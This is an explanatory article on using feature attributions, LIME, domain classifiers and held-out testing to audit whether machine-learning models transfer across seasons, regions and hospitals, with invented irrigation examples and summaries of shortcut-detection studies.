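# Using explanations to audit whether an AI decision system will work in another season or region

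## What an audit of transfer asks, and what an explanation can show

An audit of transfer examines whether an AI decision system that performs well in one season or region will perform acceptably in another. For example, a hospital may be considering a diagnostic model that another hospital developed, or a growers' cooperative may want to reuse last summer's irrigation model this summer. The season, place or population that the model was trained on is its training setting, and the one it moves to is the new setting. The model transfers if its performance stays acceptable after the move. The auditor typically has the model, its training records and some inputs from the new setting, such as this week's X-rays or this month's soil readings, but few or no outcomes from that setting. In the irrigation example, nobody will know how much water the fields needed this summer until after the system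 has made its decisions for the season.

Waiting does not always solve this problem. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives the example of a lender that eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have.

An AI decision system can be simple. ECIIA's *Auditing a Digital Insurance World* (2023), a paper from the European confederation of internal auditors' institutes, adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that influences its environment by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The analysis behind the model may be automated or manual, so a score with two weights qualifies if its output controls a pump.

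Internal auditors and public audit offices each do some of this work. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* introduces a white paper and audit catalogue that the British office wrote with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany. One problem it lists is that a model's developers are almost never the people who own it within the decision process, and the owners may not pass on their requirements. This is awkward for transfer because the developers know which summer the data came from, the owners know where the system will be used next, and it may be nobody's job to compare the two.

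Under the EU AI Act's rule on data sets, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data behind a high-risk system must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. The rule does not mention seasons, though "contextual" seems broad enough to include them. *Recital 122*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that a system should be presumed to comply with the data-governance rule if its provider trained and tested it on data from the intended setting, though the system may still be inaccurate in that setting.

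Explanations appeal to auditors in this position because they can be computed without outcomes. Anyone with the model and the inputs can calculate how much each input contributed to each prediction. Whether these contributions can substitute for the missing outcomes depends on what has changed between the two settings.

### Three kinds of shift

A model learns from pairs of inputs x and outcomes y, which follow some joint distribution p(x, y) in the training setting. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one in the new setting. The joint distribution factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

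Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation p(y|x) does not. For example, a model that finds mildew in photographs of leaves might be trained in June sun and used under October cloud. The pictures get darker, but the correct label for a given picture is the same in either month. Mougan Navarro describes a change of place, in which a model detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. The training recordings come from quiet hospital rooms and have a clear start and finish. Users at home cough into their phones over background noise, and the recording may begin halfway through. Covariate shift can still reduce accuracy, because a model may have learned the relation badly in a range where it had few examples.

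Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same inputs lead to different outcomes. A soil reading that calls for a lot of water in July, when the plants are fruiting, may call for little in September, and the same reading may call for different amounts on sand and on clay. In both examples, the model has no column for something that affects the outcome (crop stage or soil type). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data to such missing variables and hidden confounders, and contrasts this with computer vision, where people label different images consistently and changes in the inputs are more common.

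Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the distribution of cases with a given outcome, p(x|y), stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which come from pneumonia patients. For months the model classifies about 0.1% of X-rays as positive, but in January it classifies 5% as positive. *MLHOps* (2023) describes a regional example, in which a diagnostic classifier is moved between populations where the disease is more or less common.

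These kinds overlap. If pneumonia becomes more common while its appearance stays fixed, the probability of disease given any X-ray rises, by Bayes' rule. An increase in prevalence from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the odds of disease by about 53 for every image. An image that justified a probability of 1% in August would then justify about 35% in January, so p(y|x) has changed too.

That order is useful, because it lets Lipton and colleagues estimate the new prevalence without a single new diagnosis. If pneumonia looks the same in both months, the model's error rates among the sick and among the healthy must also stay the same, since the model has only the image to go on. Say (these error rates are invented) that it flags 80% of pneumonia patients and 0.02% of everyone else. In August it flags about 0.1% of all patients. In January it flags 5%, so the prevalence π must satisfy

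$$0.8\,\pi + 0.0002\,(1-\pi) = 0.05,$$

which makes π about 6.2%, higher than the share the model flags. With more outcomes the same step becomes a system of linear equations, built from the confusion matrix (the table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class). It has a unique solution provided that matrix is invertible, which for two classes only means that the model flags the sick at a different rate from the healthy.

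The estimate is only as good as the assumption behind it. If the winter also brought a strain of pneumonia that looks different on an X-ray, the equation would still have a solution, but it would be wrong. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that a direct test for label shift needs fewer outcomes from the new setting than a test for concept shift, because the label shift test compares only how often each outcome occurs, not how outcomes relate to inputs.

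### Feature attribution

A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input a number for its contribution. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, which comes from coalition game theory, where it divides a joint surplus among the players. SHAP is the software commonly used to compute it.

Let N be the set of a model's n inputs. For one case and any subset T of the inputs, let v(T) be the model's average prediction when the inputs in T keep the values they have in this case and the rest vary as they do in the training data, minus the model's overall average prediction. The Shapley value of input j is

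$$S_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr).$$

The bracket is what input j adds once the inputs in T are in place. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in T come before j. So the formula averages j's contribution over every ordering. The values for one case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

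For a linear model with independent inputs, the average becomes trivial. Fixing input j at its value x moves the prediction by the weight times the distance of x from the training mean, and it does so whichever inputs came before. Hence

$$S_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j),$$

weight times (value minus training mean). The reference point matters in an audit. An auditor who recomputes the mean on the new season's data will get attributions that average zero there by construction, and a shift in the average will vanish from view.

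When inputs are correlated, "the rest vary" can mean two things. The remaining inputs can be drawn from their own distribution, regardless of the values already fixed, or from the distribution they have in real cases with those fixed values. The second method can give credit to an input that the model ignores, because that input correlates with one the model uses. An auditor who wants to know what the model relies on should therefore prefer the first.

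### An invented irrigation model

Suppose a model scores a field's need for water as

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{dryness} + 0.4 \times \text{temperature}.$$

This invented example is deliberately set up to favour the explanation. Both inputs are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training season, and they vary independently. The score fits that season exactly. A field with dryness 1.5 and temperature 0.5 scores 1.1, with dryness contributing 0.9 and temperature 0.2. The explanation has perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

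In case A, the next season is 2 units cooler in every field, and the true relation between weather and water need still holds. The mean attribution of temperature moves from 0 to 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, a shift of twice its standard deviation in the training season. The system's error is still zero, because the score falls by as much as the fields' need for water. An auditor who treats such a shift as an alarm will stop the system unnecessarily.

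In case B the weather repeats itself, so both inputs have the same distribution as before. However, the growers have planted a deep-rooted variety, and the true weight of dryness is now 0.1. The model still uses 0.6, so its attributions do not change. Its error in each field is now 0.5 times dryness, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. A grower would do better to ignore the model and give every field the same average amount. The mean squared error would then equal the variance of the true need between fields, which is now only 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17.

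A change in attributions is thus neither necessary for failure (case B) nor sufficient for it (case A), because the formula uses only the model, the inputs and a reference average, and not the outcomes. A better attribution method that used the same information would not help. In case B that information is the same as in a season when nothing went wrong, so any such method must return the same result for both seasons.

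Mougan Navarro proposes attributions as a monitoring tool but states that a shift in explanations cannot indicate concept shift. In one of his experiments, attributions do respond to concept shift. He draws one sample of two input variables, creates two sets of outcomes for it with the variables' roles swapped, and trains a separate model on each set. The inputs, outcomes and predictions have matching distributions, but the two models' attributions differ. However, the second model was trained on the new outcomes, and an auditor with enough of those to train a model could also measure the old model's error directly.

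Attributions can shift harmlessly in less obvious ways than in case A. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. In the new data, the inputs swap ranges. Both attributions shift, but the overall distribution of predictions stays the same and the sum is still the right answer.

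The attributions show how much the model's error would grow if a learned relation failed. If dryness stopped mattering altogether, the irrigation model's mean squared error would rise to 0.36; if temperature did, it would rise to 0.16. So the auditor should ask the agronomist about dryness first. In case B, the agronomist knows about the new variety and could tell the auditor that the relation will break, which the attributions don't show. The attributions also miss any influence that was irrelevant in the training season but matters in the new one. Its weight is zero, so its attribution is zero however large an error it causes, and an agronomist would not notice it by looking at the attributions.

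An audit can show more once a modest number of outcomes from the new season or region are available. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) describes a method that searches for a small set of inputs whose changed relation to the outcome accounts for a model's loss of performance. The paper reports that the method needs few samples from the new setting, but those samples must be labelled.

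### The domain classifier

An auditor can measure how much the inputs have shifted without any outcome data by training a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell inputs from the training setting apart from inputs from the new one. The auditor pools the inputs from both settings, labels each row with its origin, trains the classifier on some of the rows to predict that label, and scores it on the rest. The usual score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the classifier ranks a random row from the new setting above a random row from the training setting. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC closer to 1 indicates a larger shift.

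Comparing the inputs one at a time is simpler but can miss a change in how they vary together. Mougan Navarro drew 50,000 samples from each of two pairs of inputs, uncorrelated in the first pair and correlated at 0.2 in the second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, found no difference in either input alone, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. A nonlinear classifier that combines inputs might find the difference, but a linear one can't because neither average has changed. An AUC near 0.5 therefore means only that this classifier, with these columns, could not separate the settings. Conversely, a classifier given the date or latitude will reach an AUC of 1 even if nothing about the crop has changed.

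On the irrigation model, the domain classifier fails in the same cases as the attributions did. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the classifier's best possible AUC is 0.92 in case A, where the model makes no errors, and 0.5 in case B, where the model is worse than useless. Mougan and colleagues train the classifier on attributions instead of inputs, so that it disregards changes in inputs that the model ignores. They call this variant the explanation shift detector. They do not claim that it overcomes the general limit, and they cite theorems on the impossibility of predicting a model's degradation from unlabelled data.

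### Random splits and held-out settings

Developers have outcomes from the training setting, and they usually split these records at random, training the model on most of them and testing it on the rest. The test records therefore come from the same weeks, fields and sensors as the training records. The irrigation model has zero error on a random split of the training season, and it would have zero error on that test whatever the conditions were in the next season.

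The trouble is worst when the model has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the training setting but has no stable connection with it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut by adding a translucent watermark to 80% of 4,800 dog photographs and 20% of 4,800 cat photographs. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUC of 0.92 on a random split of the same pictures, but only 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common in both classes. In a companion study, where brightness predicted whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

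The random split also ranked the models in the wrong order. On test pictures where the watermark indicated the class, the networks trained on such pictures scored 0.92, while those trained with the watermark spread evenly scored 0.89. When the watermark no longer indicated the class, the first group fell to 0.79 and the second stayed at 0.89. A developer with only the first kind of data would have chosen the model that transfers worse. More shuffling would not have helped, because these scores are already averages over five random splits and five starting points for the training.

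Clark and colleagues applied five image attribution methods to networks that had learned the shortcut, and all five highlighted the watermark, giving it about twice the importance of an average part of the picture. The methods did the same for networks that had seen the watermark equally often on cats and dogs, and so had no reason to use it. Across both groups, the presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 61% to 70% of the variation in its attributed importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for 2% or 3%. An auditor would have found it very hard to tell from the highlighted pictures which networks had the shortcut. The finding concerns pixels and deep networks, and the exact attributions of a linear score do not have this problem. But it means that an auditor needs to check fidelity, which the irrigation example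 assumed was perfect.

A developer can test against the outcomes that explanations leave out by keeping a whole season or region out of training and testing only on that. The test records then differ from the training records in roughly the way the next setting's will. If the irrigation developers had held out an earlier summer in which dryness counted for only 0.1, the test would have shown the error of 0.25 before anyone opened a valve. A developer with records from several regions can hold out each in turn, as researchers do with crop models.

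The test requires labelled records from at least two settings, so a developer with one summer of data cannot run it. It also covers only the kinds of change that some past season or region already contains. If the deep-rooted variety is new this year, the results for every held-out summer will look fine. The number of records can also mislead, because ten thousand fields from one held-out summer still give only one measurement of transfer. A cooperative with three summers on file gets three measurements. If they come out at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.25, their average is of little use in deciding about the fourth summer, and the auditor would do better to find out what happened in the third.

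## Snow in the wolf photographs, and a blinded test of auditors

The best-known case of an explanation exposing a shortcut involves photographs of wolves and huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier that labelled an animal a wolf whenever the picture contained snow, and showed its predictions to graduate students. Almost all of the students identified the problem after seeing explanations of the predictions. These came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a feature attribution method that the paper introduced.

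The researchers had deliberately built the fault into the classifier, so they knew what a good explanation should point to, which an auditor usually doesn't know. A later group planted shortcuts in models without telling some of the people inspecting them what to look for, and the results were much less encouraging.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME needs only the ability to run the model, f, on new inputs. To explain the prediction for a picture x, the software first divides the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches are visible, with a zero for each patch that the software has painted grey. The software then makes many altered copies of the picture. For each copy z, it picks at random how many patches to keep and which ones, greys out the rest, and records the model's prediction f(z). Finally,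 it fits a simple model g to these predictions, in which each visible patch adds a fixed weight. The explanation is the g that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the squared misfit between g and the model. The factor π gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. D is the distance between copy and original, and σ sets how fast the influence fades as D grows. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. In practice, LIME allows at most K patches. The exact problem is intractable, so LIME first selects K patches with the lasso (a regression that sets weak weights to zero) and then fits their weights by least squares. The user typically sees a picture with only the positively weighted patches visible and everything else grey.

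Suppose a picture has three patches, showing the animal, snow and trees. The classifier's probability of "wolf" (again, the numbers are invented) is 0.9 when the snow patch is visible and 0.2 when it is greyed out, regardless of the other two patches. If g may include a constant, the best fit is 0.2, plus 0.7 if the snow is visible. An explanation limited to one patch will show the snow, and it will have perfect fidelity.

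Now suppose the probability is 0.9 only when snow and trees are both visible, and 0.2 otherwise. No sum of separate weights can match these probabilities. If all combinations count equally, the best fit gives snow and trees a weight of 0.35 each and is off by 0.175 on every altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

Greying out patches also cannot reveal that a model relies on something all the patches share. In the paper's example, a model might label photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

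### Wolves, huskies and 27 students

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and trained a logistic regression on the output of the network's first pooling layer, an early stage that captures little more than edges and colours. On 60 further photographs, this classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

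The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the researchers had included two mistakes, a wolf without snow labeled as a husky and a husky in snow labeled as a wolf. They asked whether the student trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how the student thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

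Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

The experiment had no control group. The same students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and a second look might have helped some of them without any explanation. Twelve suspected the snow before they saw any explanations, probably because it could account for both of the classifier's mistakes. An auditor can see that a husky has been mislabelled, but nobody can tell from a soil reading that an irrigation model is wrong. The students also never saw explanations of a reliable classifier, so we don't know how many would have lost trust in that too.

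In a separate experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier lost in a new setting. They trained it to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a standard collection of newsgroup messages. LIME showed that its predictions rested on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words from the data, then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages about each subject. The first classifier scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup messages but only 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. The second scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages.

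As with the watermarked cats and dogs, the classifier that transferred worse scored higher in the training setting. Paid online workers who saw both classifiers' explanations side by side were good at picking the better one, and they needed only six documents with at most six words highlighted in each. The workers knew something about religion and could see that "Posting" had nothing to do with it. They were also choosing between two classifiers, whereas an auditor may have just one to accept or reject.

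Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested people on huskies and wolves again, with controls that the first experiment lacked. They recruited 1,150 people across three tasks. Participants studied pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, an attribution map. They then predicted the model's answers on new pictures without maps. One group saw no maps during the study phase either. Another saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the picture, computed without using the model, in case any map would make people pay closer attention.

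By the third session on the husky task, the group without maps predicted 62.9% of the model's answers correctly, and the group with uninformative maps predicted 61.4%. Participants reached 84.1% with Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image networks, and 67.9% with the weakest of the six methods. So the benefit in the wolf experiment was probably real, although LIME was not among the six. But on a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, no method raised the overall score above that of the group without maps.

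The husky task is still a standard test. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses it to find out whether people can detect bias using a newer kind of explanation. But the model in this task always has the fault, so the task doesn't test whether people can recognize a model without it, which a real audit also requires.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) begin with an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and they ask whether explanations would let her find out. They also cite an example from outside experiments, a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner.

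The researchers trained models on images after adding a cue to one class only, so that they would know the right answer in advance. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a text tag ("MGH"), vertical stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images from the pre-puberty group.

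They then checked that each model had really learned the cue. For a cue c attached to class j, the spurious score of a model f is

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

The score is the share of clean pictures that switch to class j when someone adds the cue, counting only pictures that the model first put in another class. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A sound model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Computing the score requires only the model, some pictures and a guess at the cue, without outcomes or explanations. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can therefore paste the tag onto images from the new setting and count how many predictions change.

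The three reliability measures compare explanations of shortcut models with explanations of sound ones:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) takes a shortcut model and a picture containing the cue, and compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. High is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the explanations that a shortcut model and a sound model give for the same clean picture. This represents an auditor who has no pictures with the cue in them. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's explanations then look normal.
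- The false alarm measure (FAM) makes the same comparison on pictures that contain the cue. Here too a high value is bad, because the sound model's explanations then look like those of the faulty one. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal explanation of a shortcut.

For attribution maps, these are all structural similarity scores, where 1 means the images are identical. Adebayo and colleagues counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They tested four methods, all based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes. The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

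| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Tag: FAM-GT | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: CCM | Blur: FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

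All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model did not rely on it at all. Guided backpropagation had the best score for detection and the worst for false alarms. On the dog photographs, the maps for shortcut models and sound models were nearly impossible to tell apart. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for shortcut models and 0.76 for sound ones, so its maps looked slightly more like evidence of a shortcut in models that had none. When the cue was a blur, no method scored above 0.35 for detection on any of the three data sets, even though the researchers knew exactly where the cue was.

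The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Three of the methods score below 0.4 on the tag, which on the paper's scale means that the faulty model's maps differ from the sound model's even on clean pictures. But the engineer has no sound model to compare theirs with. Two sound models trained from different starting points would also give somewhat different maps, and without a figure for that difference, we can't tell whether 0.37 is reassuring or alarming.

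Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation (TCAV), the auditor supplies example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and the method measures how sensitive a class's score is to that concept inside the network. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. If the auditor didn't test for a tag, the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, didn't reveal the fault. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given test image. When the test image had a tag, more tagged training images ranked near the top for a faulty model, but an auditor would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked ones had in common.

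The paper also reports a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers assigned them at random to one of two groups, warned one group explicitly about possible spurious cues, and told the other nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

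| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned participants did not clearly reject a shortcut model with any of the explanations, and that warned participants did so only with TCAV. This seems right, though SmoothGrad and TCAV did help unwarned participants somewhat. Each lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a panel that gave it would be unlikely to stop a deployment. Influence functions did not help, since they produced the same rating for every model.

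Ribeiro's students had not been warned about snow either, and they did much better. Part of the reason may be that they saw two revealing mistakes and were asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Snow is also easier to guess than a blurred background. A map can show that the background matters, but the auditor still has to work out whether the classifier is using its sharpness, its colour or its contents.

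### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than these measures suggest. One of their complaints is that the measures have no natural zero. On the known-signal measure, an ideal attribution map they constructed to highlight exactly the right area scored 1.000, while a useless map of random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.001 for two random images, so the result must depend heavily on how one generates and scales the noise, which itself makes the measure awkward to use.

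Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 means it found no usable information. In theory, a perfect classifier's loss would be 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. This divergence ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. They report accuracy instead because their classifiers mostly fell short of that ideal.

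The pictures were simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. Attribution maps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes, depending on the cue, and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional shapes. The classifier did nearly as well on three-dimensional shapes from unrelated classes with no cue in the picture, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would give a person a hint. Influence-based explanations scored 0.68 to 0.89, and extracted concepts scored 0.57 to 0.74.

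This supports the claim that explanations carry traces of a shortcut, even on pictures without the cue, but it helps the engineer with the knee X-rays much less. To train the classifier, she would need many models that she knows have the same shortcut, so somebody must already have thought of the hospital tag to plant it. Anybody who has thought of the tag can paste it onto some X-rays and compute the spurious score in an afternoon, without training 200 models. Cardozo and colleagues do not show that a classifier trained on one kind of cue recognises another, and a person looking at the maps cannot use information that only the classifier can detect.

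### What the maps respond to

In a study by Clark and colleagues, maps for pictures of cats and dogs highlighted a watermark whether or not it had been informative in training, which probably explains the false alarms. The researchers designed the study to separate several possible reasons for the highlighting. The model may use the watermark to tell the classes apart, which is what an auditor hopes to learn. It may also need to subtract the watermark to detect the animal underneath, or the watermark may be unfamiliar or simply stand out. To test for unfamiliarity, they also trained networks on pictures with no watermark.

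On test pictures without the watermark, the maps for all the networks gave that area about average importance. When the watermark was present, the maps gave it the most importance in the networks trained without it. An auditor who computes maps on pictures from a new region may therefore see high importance on a feature that was absent from the training pictures, such as a different label on the X-rays, and wrongly conclude that the model learned to depend on it.

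The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures and the task stayed the same, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet with two of the five methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark now received less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except with the networks that had never seen a watermark. For integrated gradients, the formula suggests why:

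$$IG_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The first factor is the distance of pixel i from a baseline picture, which is normally all zeros. With that baseline, a pixel with the value 0 gets no importance, however the model uses it. These are the black pixels under the usual code and the white pixels under the reversed code.

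In the companion study with animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share of importance when a whole picture was brightened and a smaller share when it was darkened, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, is an older method that traces activations back to the pixels. It gave lightness extra importance on altered pictures only for networks that had learned to use lightness, as an auditor would want, but it failed in the watermark study like the others.

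Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on how conspicuous something is than on how much the model uses it. The husky study by Colin and colleagues suggests that the maps can't depend on conspicuousness alone. Their uninformative maps marked what was conspicuous and helped nobody, while integrated gradients, which performed badly in the watermark study, raised participants' accuracy to 73.2%. A map of a model that relies on snow can evidently help people learn the model's rule. Clark and colleagues asked whether the maps distinguish that model from one that doesn't rely on snow, and found that they barely do. They tested one kind of network with default settings, and they did not test LIME. LIME measures how the prediction changes when a patch is greyed out, so it may be less sensitive to brightness itself, although greying out white snow also alters a picture more than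 greying out a grey rock.

### Looking for huskies in the snow

Even when a map shows exactly what a model relies on, the auditor still has to judge whether that cue is spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that maps of chest X-ray networks showed reliance on left–right markers in the same way as reliance on lung opacity. Nothing in the maps distinguished the spurious cue from the genuine one. An auditor therefore does better to add a highlighted patch to a list of suspected cues drawn up in advance and test it on the model directly.

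*UNMASK* (2026) describes one such test for text classifiers. It measures how often the model predicts the label associated with a cue when the cue is present but the correct label is different. It then uses a one-sided test of two proportions to compare this rate with the rate in examples without the cue. For the wolf classifier, the auditor would check whether the model mislabels huskies as wolves more often in snow than on grass.

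*UNMASK* runs this test on the training data, where it would have failed for the wolves because Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen their 20 photographs so that no husky stood in snow, leaving none to count. The auditor would have to find photographs of huskies in snow elsewhere, or paint snow under some huskies and compute the spurious score. Either way, the auditor must first suspect snow. Testing on a held-out season would not have required that. On summer photographs of both animals, the classifier would have called most of the wolves huskies, and its accuracy would have revealed a problem before anyone knew the cause.

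## Chest X-ray models moved to other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test across hospitals instead of seasons. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one or two American hospital systems, then tested them at another. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether X-ray networks keep their accuracy at outside hospitals.

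The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). All the detectors used DenseNet-121, a standard image network first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The AUCs on X-rays kept out of training were as follows.

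| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai detectors each did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% interval for the NIH detector there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so a loss as large as the one at Mount Sinai could easily have gone unnoticed.

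The detector trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 in Indiana. But it did only about as well on either hospital's patients alone as a detector trained just on that hospital's X-rays, so the high pooled score must come from comparisons between patients of different hospitals.

### How the hospital's identity predicts pneumonia

Write h for the hospital, x for the image and π for the pneumonia rate at that hospital. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has pneumonia are

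$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia}\mid x,h)}{P(\text{no pneumonia}\mid x,h)} = \frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}\times\frac{p(x\mid \text{pneumonia},h)}{p(x\mid \text{no pneumonia},h)}.$$

The first factor, the odds of disease before seeing the image, is 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of about 43. The second is the evidence in the image. If two X-rays show equally suspicious lungs, a network trained on the pooled data will therefore make fewer errors by giving the Mount Sinai patient about 43 times the odds. It only has to recognise the hospital from the image to do this. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.

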